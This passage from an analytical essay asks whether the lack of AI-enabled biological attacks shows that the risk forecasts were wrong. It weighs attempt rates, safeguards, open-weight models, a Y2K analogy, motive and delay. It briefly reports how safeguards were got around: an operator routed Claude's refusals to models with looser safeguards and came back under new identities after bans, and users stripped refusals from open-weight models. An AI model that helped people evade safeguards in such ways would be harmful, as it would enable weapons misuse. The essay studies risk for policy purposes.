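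Skeptics can strengthen their argument by counting attempts instead of epidemics, because attempts should be more common. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious attempt in 100 causes an epidemic on the scale the experts considered. Their two rates then imply 0.3 and 1.5 attempts a year. The probability of eighteen months without an attempt would be 64% at the lower rate and 11% at the higher one, so the absence of an attempt would favor the lower rate by a factor of about six. This assumes that the public hears about every attempt. If it hears about only one in five, the factor falls to about 1.4. Skeptics therefore need a good record of failed attempts, which nobody has.

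Waiting for an attack is also a slow way to learn what models can do. In the eight-week laboratory trial, the completion counts favored no effect over a doubling by about 2.6 to 1. At the experts' two rates, it would take nearly 80 years without an attack to provide evidence that strong. After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute slightly lowered their estimated chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

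### Safeguards and open-weight models

Amodei's 2023 forecast concerned systems without appropriate guardrails. His defenders can therefore reply that safeguards prevented attacks, so the forecast's condition was never met.

Safeguards have obstructed some people. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude from using the company's more capable models, leaving only weaker ones. But the safeguards have had large gaps. In September 2025, Anthropic was applying its special classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family, and the Wall Street Journal's findings suggest that ChatGPT answered many requests it should have refused. In the case linked to a military institute, the operator used a platform that automatically sent requests to models with looser safeguards when Claude refused them. After Anthropic banned the accounts,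 the operator came back under new identities.

Open-weight models provide a better test of the reply. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. A skilled user can also remove the refusals, as Gopal and colleagues did in 2023. These models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months. If safeguards on closed models were all that prevented attacks, that protection should have started to fail once open models caught up.

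If open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, an open model could have matched Opus 4 at some point between November 2025 and May 2026, and safeguards on Claude would not have stopped anyone from using it. This creates a problem for anyone who thinks both that the closed models of mid-2025 could take a novice through an attack and that safeguards explain the absence of one. If those models lacked the capability, there were no novice-led attacks of this kind for their safeguards to prevent.

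On those assumptions, an equivalent open model had been available for only four and a half to ten and a half months by early October 2026. Even if its release led to one visible attempt a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be between 42% and 69%. If closed models first reached the capability with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, open models may not have it yet. An open model that matches Opus 4 on general tests may also be worse at biology, and would-be attackers may not know how to run it.

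Private use also makes the record of attempts less complete. Anthropic could describe the misuse it found because the misuse happened on its own service. In a case unrelated to biology, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on a local model and kept working after Anthropic banned the account. A person planning a biological attack with a local model would not appear in any AI company's report.

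The experts' estimates do not show that current safeguards explain the absence of an attack. They put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. They lowered it to 0.4% when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume that frontier models had to be both closed and protected, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen orders. In January 2026, Amodei noted that the United States still had no federal screening requirement, and cited a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have caught.

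### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it can be to tell successful prevention from a false alarm. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 the programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with few serious failures. A US Senate committee called its final report *Crisis Averted*, but the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the effort had been unnecessary.

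The small number of computer failures when the date changed to 2000 could not settle whether the Y2K repairs had been needed. Few systems would have failed whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair.

Other evidence showed that the fault was real. Before 2000, engineers set the clocks forward on unrepaired computers and watched some of them go wrong. The fault also did some harm where nobody had fixed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test.

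But countries such as Italy and many small businesses had prepared much less and still had few serious problems. That suggests others spent too much, though the comparison is imperfect because many of those who prepared less also relied less on computers, and they could use software that someone else had already repaired. The most reasonable conclusion is that the danger was real and some of the repairs were essential, but many people paid for more protection than they needed.

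Testing a model with its safeguards off is like setting a computer's clock forward to check for the Y2K bug. The laboratory trial did this with mid-2025 models and found no large effect on novices, which is evidence against the view that safeguards on those models were preventing many attacks. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models. Open-weight models are an imperfect equivalent of the countries that did little to prepare for Y2K.

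The most direct evidence of prevention would be a foiled attack, such as the arrest of someone who had the materials and a clear plan, and whose messages showed that a model's refusals had delayed the work. One such case would be far more informative than another year without an attack. None of Anthropic's five biological cases provides this kind of evidence, because none involved clear intent to attack.

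Anthropic found clearer intent in another field. It reported that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. The case shows that people will use a model in a real weapons program and that an outsider might never hear of their failures, though it does not show that anyone is doing the same with biology.

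The comparison with the Y2K bug is imperfect. Every computer reached the feared date on the same night, so a repair program that had fixed nothing would have been exposed within hours. Biological attacks have no date after which the danger has clearly passed, so a mistaken warning about them is harder to disprove.

### Motive

Capable people may also have no wish to attack. Amodei calls this the best objection to his own worries and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. He argues that the ability and the desire to release a plague may be negatively correlated, because people with the ability tend to be disciplined specialists with promising careers and a lot to lose. A disturbed person who wants to kill may lack the patience for months of work, even with a model's help. Biological weapons also endanger the attacker and are hard to aim at particular people.

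Amodei doesn't think society should rely on this. He points out that ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, will spend a long time preparing, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once". He mainly fears that AI will break the correlation by giving a specialist's ability to people who have the motive but not the discipline.

A lack of motive can explain the absence of attacks even if the models are capable, but it also makes that capability less dangerous. Suppose 10,000 people could carry out an attack unaided, and one in a million of them tries each year. There would be one attempt a century. If models extended the ability to a million people with the same motives, there would be one attempt a year. If the newly capable people were ten times as likely to try, as they might be if Amodei is right about the correlation, there would be ten a year. At that rate,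 the chance of eighteen months without an attempt would be about one in three million, provided attempts were prompt and visible.

The absence of an attack is therefore strong evidence that capability and motive aren't both widespread, provided attempts quickly become visible. It can't show which is lacking. A skeptic may conclude that the models don't help enough, while Amodei may conclude that very few people want to carry out an attack. If Amodei is right about motive, though, he also has to accept a lower estimate of the risk, at least until motives change.

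### Delay

Attacks may also lag behind capability. An attacker has to discover that a model can help, decide to use it, find materials and a place to work, and learn from mistakes. Amodei imagines a model guiding a person over weeks or months. In the laboratory trial, eight weeks was too short for nearly everyone to finish the work.

In its 2025 essay, Anthropic gave a reason to expect a shorter delay. It noted that terrorist groups had rapidly adopted encrypted communications, cryptocurrency and social media, and wrote that "we should expect nothing different from AI". Such groups could plausibly start asking chatbots questions that quickly, and the requests reported by the Wall Street Journal are consistent with this. But setting up a laboratory takes much longer than installing a messaging app, so a group could adopt AI quickly and still be years from an attack.

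Even a modest delay between capability and attempt weakens the argument from silence. If the capability arrived in May 2025 and attempts take at least a year to prepare, only the months since May 2026 can count as evidence. Under a forecast of one visible attempt a year, the chance of having seen none by early October 2026 would then be about 69%.

But a forecast that allows an unlimited delay can't be refuted. People who use this reply should say how long a delay they expect and how many attempts they expect after it. If they expect a one-year delay and then an average of one visible attempt a year, the probability of seeing none by May 2028 would be about 14%. The probability of seeing none by May 2030 would be about 2%, and if that happened, they should give up that forecast.
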